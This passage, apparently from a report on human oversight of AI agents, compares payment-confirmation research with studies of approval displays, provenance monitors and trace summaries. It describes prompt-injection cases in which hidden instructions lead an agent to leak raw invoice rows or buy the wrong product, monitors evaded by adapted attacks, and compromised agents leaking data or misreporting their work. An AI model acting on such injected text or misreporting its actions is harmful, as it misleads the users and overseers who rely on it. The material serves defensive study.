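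The designer still has to decide which omissions the rules should forbid. In the case of report.csv, an agent copied raw invoice rows into a file that should have held only summary totals. A rule about recipients would not have helped, because "The agent sends report.csv to the auditor" is true, has one meaning and names every recipient. A program could have detected the problem only if the designer had required a statement about the file's contents, and if the program could inspect the file or had a record of how the agent made it.

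## Payment and transaction confirmation screens

Malicious software on a customer's computer can change the payee's account number in an online payment order before it reaches the bank, while the screen still shows the right one. The bank therefore sends the customer a short standard summary of the order it received, usually to a separate device, and waits for the customer to confirm it. Radio phraseology and patient handovers rely on an honest sender, but this summary has to work even when an attacker controls the computer that sent the order.

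### The European rule on dynamic linking

European law sets a minimum for what the summary contains and what a confirmation covers. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, calls the requirement dynamic linking. The chapter that contains it, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets these conditions:

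- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The code that confirms the payment is specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Banks may choose the technology. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. In one common arrangement, the bank invents a code, stores it with the order and sends the customer a text message containing the code and the payment details. In another, the customer's bank card holds a secret key, and a small card reader calculates the code:

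code = F(key, amount, payee's account number, a value used only once)

The bank has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

Suppose the finance manager owes the auditor €4,800. If malicious software changes the account number after the manager has obtained the code, the bank's calculation no longer matches the code and the bank rejects the payment. If the software changes the number earlier, before the bank sends its summary, the summary shows the thief's account and the code is valid for that account, so only the manager can stop the payment, by noticing the wrong number.

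The rule also applies to batches, such as a company's monthly salaries, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how banks could manage this technically, since a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. This is harder for the person approving the batch than for the software, because nobody will check that many numbers.

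### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the principle that the data a person reads before approving should be exactly the data the approval covers. Landrock and Pedersen used the phrase, with a question mark, in the title of a 1998 paper. The principle would apply equally to an agent's shell commands and emails if trusted software built the display from the tool call.

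Secure payment confirmation requires a display that the attacker can't alter, such as the small screen on a separate card reader. A browser on an infected computer doesn't qualify. Haupert's doctoral thesis on mobile banking in Germany, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), describes how malware can change a payment order and hide the change if the customer enters and confirms the payment on the same phone. Preventing this requires a display protected by the phone's hardware, which Haupert did not expect to become widespread for some years.

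Even with a trustworthy display, the bank can guarantee only that the summary matches the order it received, because it doesn't know what the customer meant to order. Its terms therefore require the customer to check the summary against the intended payment, which takes a separate record such as a paper invoice. But an attacker who controls the customer's mailbox can change the account number in an emailed invoice, and the customer will then approve a payment to the attacker even after carefully comparing every digit.

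### Experiments with swapped account numbers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people compare the account number in a confirmation message with the one they entered. According to Haupert, the volunteers were mostly students and knew that the study was about security. They made ten transfers at a simulated online bank and received a confirmation message for each, by email instead of by text. Two of the messages showed the wrong account number, the first with one of its eight digits changed and the second with five.

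*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Paulisch, Schmuntzsch and Rötting, 2017) reports a laboratory study in Berlin that used real text messages and card readers. In one of its three fraud scenarios, the payment details changed in the background. Haupert describes what appears to be the same experiment and says it had 25 participants.

Haupert's own experiment, also reported in Haupert and Gabert's *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019), was the largest. A hundred employees of a German software company each paid two invoices, supposedly to evaluate how easy the confirmation methods were to use. The first transfer was not tampered with. In the second, a browser extension replaced the payee's account number with one that differed in 16 of its 22 characters. It did not change the amount, because customers usually know what they owe but not the payee's account number.

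| Study | What changed | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | 1 of 8 digits | 61% of 75 people |
| AlZomai and colleagues | 5 of 8 digits | 21% of 53 people |
| Paulisch and colleagues | Payee's account number and amount | 71%, including some who noticed too late |
| Haupert | 16 of 22 characters | 82% of 100 people |

The drop from 61 to 21 per cent suggests that people notice large changes more often than small ones, but the real difference is probably smaller. Anyone who had spotted the one-digit change had reason to be suspicious later, and the people who dropped out between the two attacks may have been less careful. Haupert's participants faced the most conspicuous change of account number and still did worst, but unlike AlZomai's volunteers, they had no reason to think about fraud. The game players and the paid testers who reviewed coding agents' commands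 differed in the same way.

Haupert could tell electronically whether people opened the invoice while they were confirming a transfer:

| Opened the invoice | People | Missed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| In both transfers | 11 | 2 |
| Only in the second, attacked transfer | 8 | 3 |
| Only in the first, honest transfer | 24 | 21 |
| In neither | 57 | 56 |

Of the 82 people who missed the swap, 77 had not opened the invoice during the attacked transfer, so most missed it because they never compared the numbers.

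Of the 21 people who opened the invoice only the first time and then missed the swap, 19 said afterwards that they had verified the second transfer. During that transfer, the browser page that asked for the code also displayed the payment details, including the thief's account number. Haupert concludes that people compared their phone or card reader with this page instead of with the invoice. The details matched because both showed the altered order.

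That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no group that made the second transfer without the details on the page. The second transfer also used the method each person had at home, and people may have relaxed once the first had gone smoothly. Haupert's criticism of the banks holds either way. Most German banks he looked at repeated the details on the page, which encourages customers to check against a screen they shouldn't trust. The association of cooperative banks told him that its members would stop doing this, but they had not by April 2019.

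### Layout and the confirmation code

The three confirmation methods in Haupert's experiment presented the same facts differently. The text message put everything in one line, ending with the code. The card reader showed the account number, the amount and the code one after another on a tiny screen. The banking app laid out the facts like a table. Of the 48 people who used text messages, 92 per cent missed the swap, compared with 77 per cent of the 31 who used card readers and 67 per cent of the 21 who used the app.

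This is some evidence that labelled fields work better than running text. Haupert attributes the app's lead to its layout, since the app and the text message took equally long to use, and the three methods ranked in the same order among IT staff alone. But the participants had chosen their methods long before, and people who choose an app may already be more alert. The group was also small, so the result is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 45 to 83 per cent, though most people probably approved the payment to the thief even with the best layout.

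Haupert recommends replacing the confirmation code with two buttons, "confirm" and "cancel". He argues that customers think the code is the important part of the message and hurry past the payment details to reach it. Apple's phones and computers make it easier to skip the details by offering to fill in the code from a text message, showing the amount but not the payee. Two buttons would remove the distraction, but customers still may not read the details. The paid testers of Claude Code had no confirmation code to copy and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

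He also proposes making the comparison shorter. A European account number has two check digits after the country code, and a customer could compare only those. This would catch most random swaps. But the check digits have only 97 possible values, so a thief with many accounts could often choose one that matches.

Extra effort can also distract people from checking. In the Berlin study, the card reader often failed to pick up the payment details from the screen. Paulisch and colleagues report that people gave the device their whole attention and, once it worked, wanted to finish quickly. Some who noticed a wrong account number planned to cancel, log in and try again, and to trust the device if the same number came up a second time, although an infected computer would make the same number come up again.

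An accurate message can even reassure a fraud victim. vzbv (2024), the federation of German consumer organisations, reported on a survey in which people went through simulated frauds. Providers normally send a warning when, for example, somebody takes over a customer's means of authentication. Only 16 per cent of the people who had fallen for the fraud recognised it from this warning, and others took the message as proof that they had acted correctly. Presumably, a customer who believes a fraudster's story expects such a message, so it seems to confirm the story.

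Banks can make part of the judgement for customers. Since October 2025, European law has required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and to warn the payer if it doesn't. The finance manager can recognise a name but would need the invoice to make sense of a 22-character account number.

### Readable signatures for cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet stores its owner's private keys and uses them to sign transactions. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), which presents a prototype for explaining signature requests, notes that these signatures authorise everything the owner does, including calls to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. For years, many wallets asked owners to sign data they couldn't read.

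Suppose the manager sends 5 USDT, a token worth about a dollar, on the Ethereum network. The wallet signs a call to the token's contract, written as 136 hexadecimal digits. The first eight, a9059cbb, identify the contract's "transfer" function. The recipient's address and the amount follow, each padded with zeros to 64 digits. The amount ends in 4c4b40, which is 5,000,000 in decimal, or 5 USDT, because this contract counts in millionths of a token. A wallet that displays these digits shows the whole call, but hardly anyone can tell what they mean. Approving such data is called blind signing.

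Ethereum's *EIP712* addressed part of the problem with a standard for signing typed, structured data instead of a string of bytes. A wallet can then show a message as named fields, such as "spender", "value" and "deadline". *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for clear signing, explains that names and types are not enough, because developers choose the names for other developers and a whole number might stand for a date, a percentage or a sum of money. For instance, a deadline of 1767225600 is the start of 1 January 2026, counted in seconds from 1970.

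Their standard adds a file, called a descriptor, that contains display instructions:

1. The developer of an application writes a descriptor that lists the contract's addresses and gives a label and a format for the fields of each function.
2. The developer publishes it in an open registry. According to Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, a compatible wallet fetches the matching descriptor when the owner is about to sign.
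3. The wallet checks that the descriptor applies to this contract, decodes the data and looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places.
4. The owner sees "Send", with "5 USDT" beside "Amount" and the recipient beside "To".

Besides an approval card with separate fields, the draft standard allows a sentence with gaps, such as "Send {value} to {to}", which is shorter and suits small screens. Castillo and colleagues warn that an attacker could create a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth". The wallet might then display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", and a hasty reader would mistake the first name for the recipient. Separate fields largely avoid this risk because the odd name would stay beside "Amount" and the real address would appear beside "To". The draft therefore advises wallets to show the fields along with the sentence, or to keep them easy to reach.

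Clear signing also moves trust from the transaction to the descriptor. The developers who know a contract best are supposed to write its descriptor, but some may be dishonest. A misleading descriptor could label a dangerous call as harmless, and a false token record could make a worthless token look like USDT. Castillo and colleagues don't specify in the standard how registries should be run, but they recommend proof of who wrote each file, a public history of changes and approval by several parties. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, one participant argued that wallets should distinguish a contract with no valid descriptor from one whose descriptor the registry has removed as malicious; an owner who sees only "unknown" in both cases would miss a serious warning.

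Coverage is another limit. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* acknowledges that it is difficult to extend the standard to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. One contract call can also contain another, and a wallet that can interpret only the outer call may show the inner one as a hash, a short fingerprint from which the owner can't tell what the call would do.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign before funds could leave the wallet. Their screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signatures were valid, and the network executed exactly what the signers had signed.

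Requiring several signers offered little protection because they all relied on the same misleading display. A separate device that decoded the transaction independently could have revealed the difference if it had an accurate descriptor for that call and at least one signer read the result. Haupert's figures suggest that people can't be counted on to read it, though those who move such sums are presumably more careful than employees paying a test invoice.

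### Purchases made by agents

When an AI agent shops for someone, the user may never see a checkout page. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 so that merchants and banks could tell what the user had authorised. It records consent in mandates, which are structured documents with digital signatures. The first version has three:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent mandate | What the agent may buy, described in ordinary language, with limits such as permitted merchants or products and an expiry time |
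| Cart mandate | The exact items, price and merchant; the merchant signs the offer before the user approves it |
| Payment mandate | For the bank and the payment network: the payment details, that an agent was involved and whether the user was present |

If the user is present, the cart mandate works much like dynamic linking, except that it covers the goods as well as the amount and the payee. Software can detect any later change to the cart. If the user is away, the agent buys under the intent mandate, and the user has approved only some limits and a description written by the shopping agent. The signature proves that the description has not changed since the user approved it, but not that it captured what the user wanted.

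Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to buy toner for the office printer for less than €100. The agent writes a mandate for "toner cartridge for laser printer, under €100", and the manager signs it. Hidden instructions on a product page then steer the agent to a cartridge for a different printer, priced at €89. The purchase respects every limit in the mandate, and all the signatures are valid. If the manager had approved the cart instead, they would have seen the product number, but they would still have needed to know which number fits the printer.

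Mandates also serve as evidence in disputes over purchases, where they can count against the user. Haupert notes that banks treat a customer's deliberate failure to check a transfer as gross negligence and hold the customer liable for the full loss. A merchant could similarly argue that the manager signed for the toner. But in one experiment, 82 of 100 people confirmed a payment to the wrong account, so their confirmation was poor evidence that they had checked what they were approving.

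## An experiment with four approval displays

In an experiment published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues assigned participants to approval displays, whereas Haupert's participants had chosen their own confirmation methods. Four groups reviewed the same kinds of request from an AI agent, and each group saw a different display. Half of the requests were harmful, so the results include both a miss rate and a false refusal rate. Two of the displays contained the same facts, arranged differently.

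### One invoice request, four displays

The study's main example is the report.csv case, in which injected instructions lead an agent to put raw invoice rows into a file for an auditor who should get only summary totals. Nothing in the agent's request to send the file looks wrong.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as the blind copy to a stranger in the finance manager's email, is visible in the tool call itself.

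| Display | What it shows in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Short description | The agent wants to send report.csv to the auditor |
| Exact arguments | Also the tool call's actual arguments, such as the file and the recipient |
| Time-ordered log | Also the user's instruction and a list of everything the agent has done |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, arranged around one statement of what the email would do |

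The log includes an event in which the agent selects raw rows. The reviewer has to find that event among the others, work out that the rows went into report.csv, and remember that the user wanted to send only totals. The consequence display, which its designers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes the first two connections for the reviewer. It follows four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The original instruction appears word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
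2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record of the call, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
3. **Compose the consequence.** A single statement combines the pending action with the history that matters to it.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and any gap in the evidence appears as a gap.

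The second principle resembles dynamic linking in payments. The third adds the file's history, which would be missing from a card that only copies fields from the tool call.

In the example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would transfer the file to the approved auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, because a verdict would have given one group a fact that the log group lacked and spoiled the comparison.

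A verdict might also change how readily people refuse without making them better at choosing what to refuse. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received an AI recommendation, which was right 70 per cent of the time, needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but they were not significantly better at telling when it was. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI help.

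However, a reviewer who took the example's wording literally might refuse a harmless summary. Even a file that contains only totals is built from raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add them up. "The attachment contains raw invoice rows" would avoid this, but the software would have to track what the agent did with the rows, not just that it read them.

### What the reviewers approved

The 80 participants, 20 for each display, were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to displays at random. Each person practised on two requests and then decided on 12, of which six were harmful. The 20 people using each display therefore made 120 decisions on harmful requests and 120 on harmless ones. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

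| Display | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Time-ordered log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence display | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

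The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, on which a higher score means a more demanding task.

Most of the improvement came from extra information. The miss rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were better arranged. In the terms of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the first three displays differ in whether the relevant information is available, while the last two differ only in how easily people notice and interpret it.

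Reviewers took more than twice as long with the log as with the short description, and found the work much more demanding. Some of that extra time and effort may be avoidable. The log display added both the user's instruction and the full history, so the experiment didn't measure how much the instruction would have helped on its own. The instruction takes only one line, and it might be all a reviewer needs for local violations.

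The results for the short description are also puzzling. This group's display did not include the user's instruction or the history, so it gave participants no basis for recognising a cumulative violation. Yet they refused 54 of the 120 harmful requests. In the two groups for which Hossain and colleagues give a breakdown, 40 harmful requests were local violations and 80 were cumulative. If the short-description group saw the same mix and refused every local violation, it must have refused at least 14 of the cumulative ones, or 17.5 per cent. That is about twice the 8.3 per cent of harmless requests it refused. Perhaps participants learned the instruction from an introduction to the task, or perhaps the harmful requests looked slightly odd in themselves. If the requests did look odd, part of every group's success would be due to the test material and not to the display.

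### The effect of arrangement alone

With only 20 people per display, a few unusually careful or careless reviewers could produce a difference of 8.3 points. Hossain and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, and for task type, task length and the order of the requests. The adjusted difference in misses between the consequence display and the log was −7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The consequence display could have prevented a large share of the misses or slightly increased them.

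If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the interval still implies a probability of about 90 per cent that the consequence display reduces misses. By the same rough arithmetic, an experiment would need about 90 people per display to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The analysis was also exploratory, since the researchers had not registered it in advance.

For harmless requests, the adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The consequence display may therefore have led people to refuse more legitimate work, and Hossain and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of more than five points.

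The arrangement's clearest advantage was speed. Reviewers decided about 5.4 seconds faster than with the log, and the interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds just excludes zero. Adjusted comprehension was about five points higher, but that interval includes zero. Workload was nearly the same, presumably because people still had to read the evidence. Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (0 is perfect), was 0.143, compared with 0.164 for the log.

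### Better judgement or more caution

The groups with fuller displays approved fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, so some of the improvement could be plain caution. Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or the criterion c, but both can be calculated from their published rates. With the short description, reviewers refused 45.0 per cent of harmful requests and 8.3 per cent of harmless ones:

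d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = +0.75

The same calculation for the other displays gives:

| Display | d′ | c | Would pick the harmful request from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | +0.75 | 81% |
| Exact arguments | 1.45 | +0.56 | 85% |
| Time-ordered log | 1.60 | +0.35 | 87% |
| Consequence display | 1.77 | +0.19 | 90% |

The last column uses a formula from Stanislaw and Todorov to convert d′ into an estimate of how often a reviewer who saw one harmful and one harmless request together would pick out the harmful one.

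With each fuller display, reviewers became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and their leaning towards approval shrank. If the short-description group had kept its d′ of 1.26 but refused 14.2 per cent of harmless requests, as the consequence group did, it would have approved about 43 per cent of harmful requests instead of 55. Greater caution alone would therefore explain about 12 of the 31 points by which the miss rate fell between the first display and the last, and better discrimination would explain the rest.

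The evidence for greater caution is stronger than the evidence for better discrimination. If every decision were independent, the change in c from the first display to the last would be about four times its standard error, and the change in d′ just under twice. The rise in d′ from the log to the consequence display, 0.17, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain it. All these figures overstate the evidence, because each person made 12 decisions, which are not independent of each other. They also combine the decisions of 20 people, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend only when people have similar sensitivity and leanings.

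Longer displays may make reviewers more cautious simply because they contain more to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* found a similar effect in five language models that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the evidence stayed the same but the account of how an assistant had reached its recommendation became more detailed, false refusals rose from 58 to 96 per cent in the most susceptible model. Labelling each review with its restaurant's name sharply reduced false refusals across the models. Without the labels, about 60 per cent of false refusals cited the difficulty of matching reviews to restaurants.

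The consequence display gave people connections they could already have worked out from the log, which may be one reason their false refusals didn't fall. The labels, by contrast, gave the models a connection they couldn't make themselves. The volunteers' weak tendency to approve requests also suits a test in which half the requests are harmful, and may not last where threats are rare.

### Violations that depend on several steps

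Hossain and colleagues broke down the misses for the last two displays by type of request. The categories overlap:

| Harmful requests approved | Time-ordered log | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Requests in 12-step tasks | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

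The consequence statement made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps. Suppose the agent copies invoice rows into a working sheet, exports the sheet, puts the exported file into an archive and asks to send the archive. A statement that the archive came from invoice rows leaves out the steps in between. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short for such a history, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

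A diagram may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three summaries of an agent's work with 12 participants. Participants found errors least often with the flowchart, and they liked it least. But the flowchart showed the agent's whole process, and a diagram of one file's history would be much smaller.

The lack of benefit could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 decisions per display. The log group missed 23 per cent of these violations, compared with 32.5 per cent of harmful requests overall, so these violations were not especially hard to catch with the log.

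Surprisingly, the miss rate fell by about as much for local violations (7.5 points) as for the cumulative violations the display was designed to catch (8.8 points). If that pattern is real, some of the benefit may come from putting the user's instruction at the top and the exact action beside the history, rather than from the consequence statement. The experiment changed all these features together, so it can't separate their effects.

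### How the software finds a violation

In the experiment, every consequence statement was correct. In a real product, software would have to work out each one from the agent's activity. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this purpose, which never reads the agent's own account of what it did. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted recorder logs each tool call, its arguments and its effects.
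2. A tracker maintains a history for every file. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the histories of everything that went into it.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect, such as sending the auditor a file whose history includes raw invoice rows.
4. It compares this effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

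The second step can be written as a rule. If the agent makes report.csv from invoice rows and a vendor's note, then:

history(report.csv) ⊇ history(invoice rows) ∪ history(vendor's note)

The symbol ⊇ means that the file's history contains at least everything to its right. The tracker keeps both sources even if the agent used only one, because dropping a sensitive source would be worse than keeping an irrelevant one.

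The researchers tested the monitor on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests:

| Monitor's verdict | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 107 | 5 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 |

It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones, or 89.2 per cent overall. Each set of 120 consists of five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so the test is less varied than one with 120 different scenarios.

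The monitor depended on both the history and the user's instruction. Without its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the instruction, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning that a file is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for a check against what the user asked for. The monitor also needs a complete record, and it caught 51 of the 80 violations when part of the record was missing. It caught 60 when the attacks were adapted to evade it.

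A system that blocked every request marked "violation" or "unknown" would have stopped 94 per cent of the harmful requests and 6 per cent of the harmless ones. People with the consequence display refused 76 and 14 per cent respectively. The comparison is not a fair one, because the two tests used different requests and the monitor had a complete record and instructions it could check. Still, it raises the question of why a person should review requests that the software can already decide.

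The researchers also let the monitor block actions by two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Blocking unknown cases reduced the completion of harmless tasks much more when the record was incomplete, to only 76.7 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should handle the clear cases and send the unknown ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. In the test of 240 requests, a reviewer would have seen only eight, six of them harmful. With so few requests, the reviewer would have little chance to become habituated. The seven harmful requests that the monitor allowed would have gone ahead without anyone seeing them.

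### When the statement is wrong

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement could mislead reviewers. The statement might wrongly report that a harmless file contains forbidden data, or omit forbidden data that the monitor failed to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both dangers in other automated systems, whose users act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the systems don't flag.

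Studies of doctors suggest that the effects can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. In another, ten readers looked at scans with cancers that an AI system had missed. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the system and 39 per cent with it. Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a hospital would normally see, so they show that such errors can mislead readers but not how often this would matter in practice.

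A similar effect could cancel the benefit of the consequence display. Suppose the monitor correctly describes 89.2 per cent of harmful requests, and reviewers approve 24.2 per cent of those, as in the experiment. If they also approved every harmful request that the monitor failed to identify, their overall miss rate would be about 32 per cent, the same as with the plain log. This assumption is pessimistic because some reviewers would read the evidence anyway and the display would mark some of the gaps.

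The fourth principle is meant to protect against such errors by letting reviewers open the events behind a statement. It helps only if reviewers open them, and most of the people who missed the swapped account number in Haupert's experiment had not opened the invoice. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study that uses deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers catch them. If the study also recorded who opened the evidence, it could distinguish people who never checked from those who checked and still believed the statement.

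## Experiments with activity traces and warnings

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested displays that could repeat an agent's mistakes, unlike the statements in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. They studied how people check the finished work of a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for its user. Such an agent usually leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. The researchers wanted to present the trace to help people find more errors in less time. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology firm.

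### Three ways to summarise a trace

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display while it ran several errands at once. One errand was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed a statement in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two. Nine of the 12 participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

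For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants used each kind of summary to judge three answers, two of which were wrong.

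| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification performed best but took longest, partly because people went back to the full trace more often to understand what the agent had done. The ranking is uncertain because each summary was tested on different tasks, and the specification's tasks may have had easier errors.

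People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still misread a page.

### More confidence in missed errors

The third study tested a new display built around the specification. It linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace and marked it with a green tick (met), a yellow question mark (unknown) or a red cross (contradicted). Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

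Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, a difference of two answers out of 48. The counts in this table are a reconstruction from the published averages:

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
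| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The miss rate was 46 per cent with both displays, so the new display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the original trace. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95 per cent interval for this effect includes zero. Only the rise in confidence among people who missed an error has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

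With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one. Their doubt could have led them to check again, or helped a colleague choose which decisions to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared. The numbers are small, but it is harder to help reviewers who are wrong when they feel sure.

### Assumptions and changing standards

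Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident". The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In the terms used for approval prompts, the checklist was an agent's description.

The agent's assumptions are another difficulty. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave a discount to local residents, so the agent had to choose a day and decide whether the family lived nearby. Asking the user about every choice would be a burden, but a choice the user doesn't know about can change the answer. Participants liked seeing the assumptions listed, though some would have chosen differently, and two worried that a short list meant the summary had left something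 out.

People also changed their standards as they worked. In the first study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. The third study allowed only one correct answer to each question, so a participant with a different but defensible standard would have counted as mistaken, an error that no display could remove.

Accuracy may also have stayed level because participants could redo the task themselves in the browser, and many did. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

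### When the checks pass

A passing automatic test has long been software developers' version of the green tick. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) report that some developers who oversee coding agents treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

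In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some further checking rather than simply trusting the pass mark, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at it without recognising what it meant.

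Seeing checks fail made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the decline in attention over a long session of command prompts.

The experiment had no group without automatic checks, so it can't show that the pass mark caused the confidence. People were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so their confidence was of little use in deciding which work needed another look.

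### Warnings about a compromised agent

If a reassuring display makes people overconfident, a warning might correct that. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people recruited online. Each person worked with an AI agent on three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In every task, the agent behaved as though an attacker had compromised it, by giving skewed advice, disclosing private information or doing something else the user hadn't asked for. Participants didn't know the study was about security.

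After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

| Warning | What the person saw | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | One general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with every reply | 20.0% |
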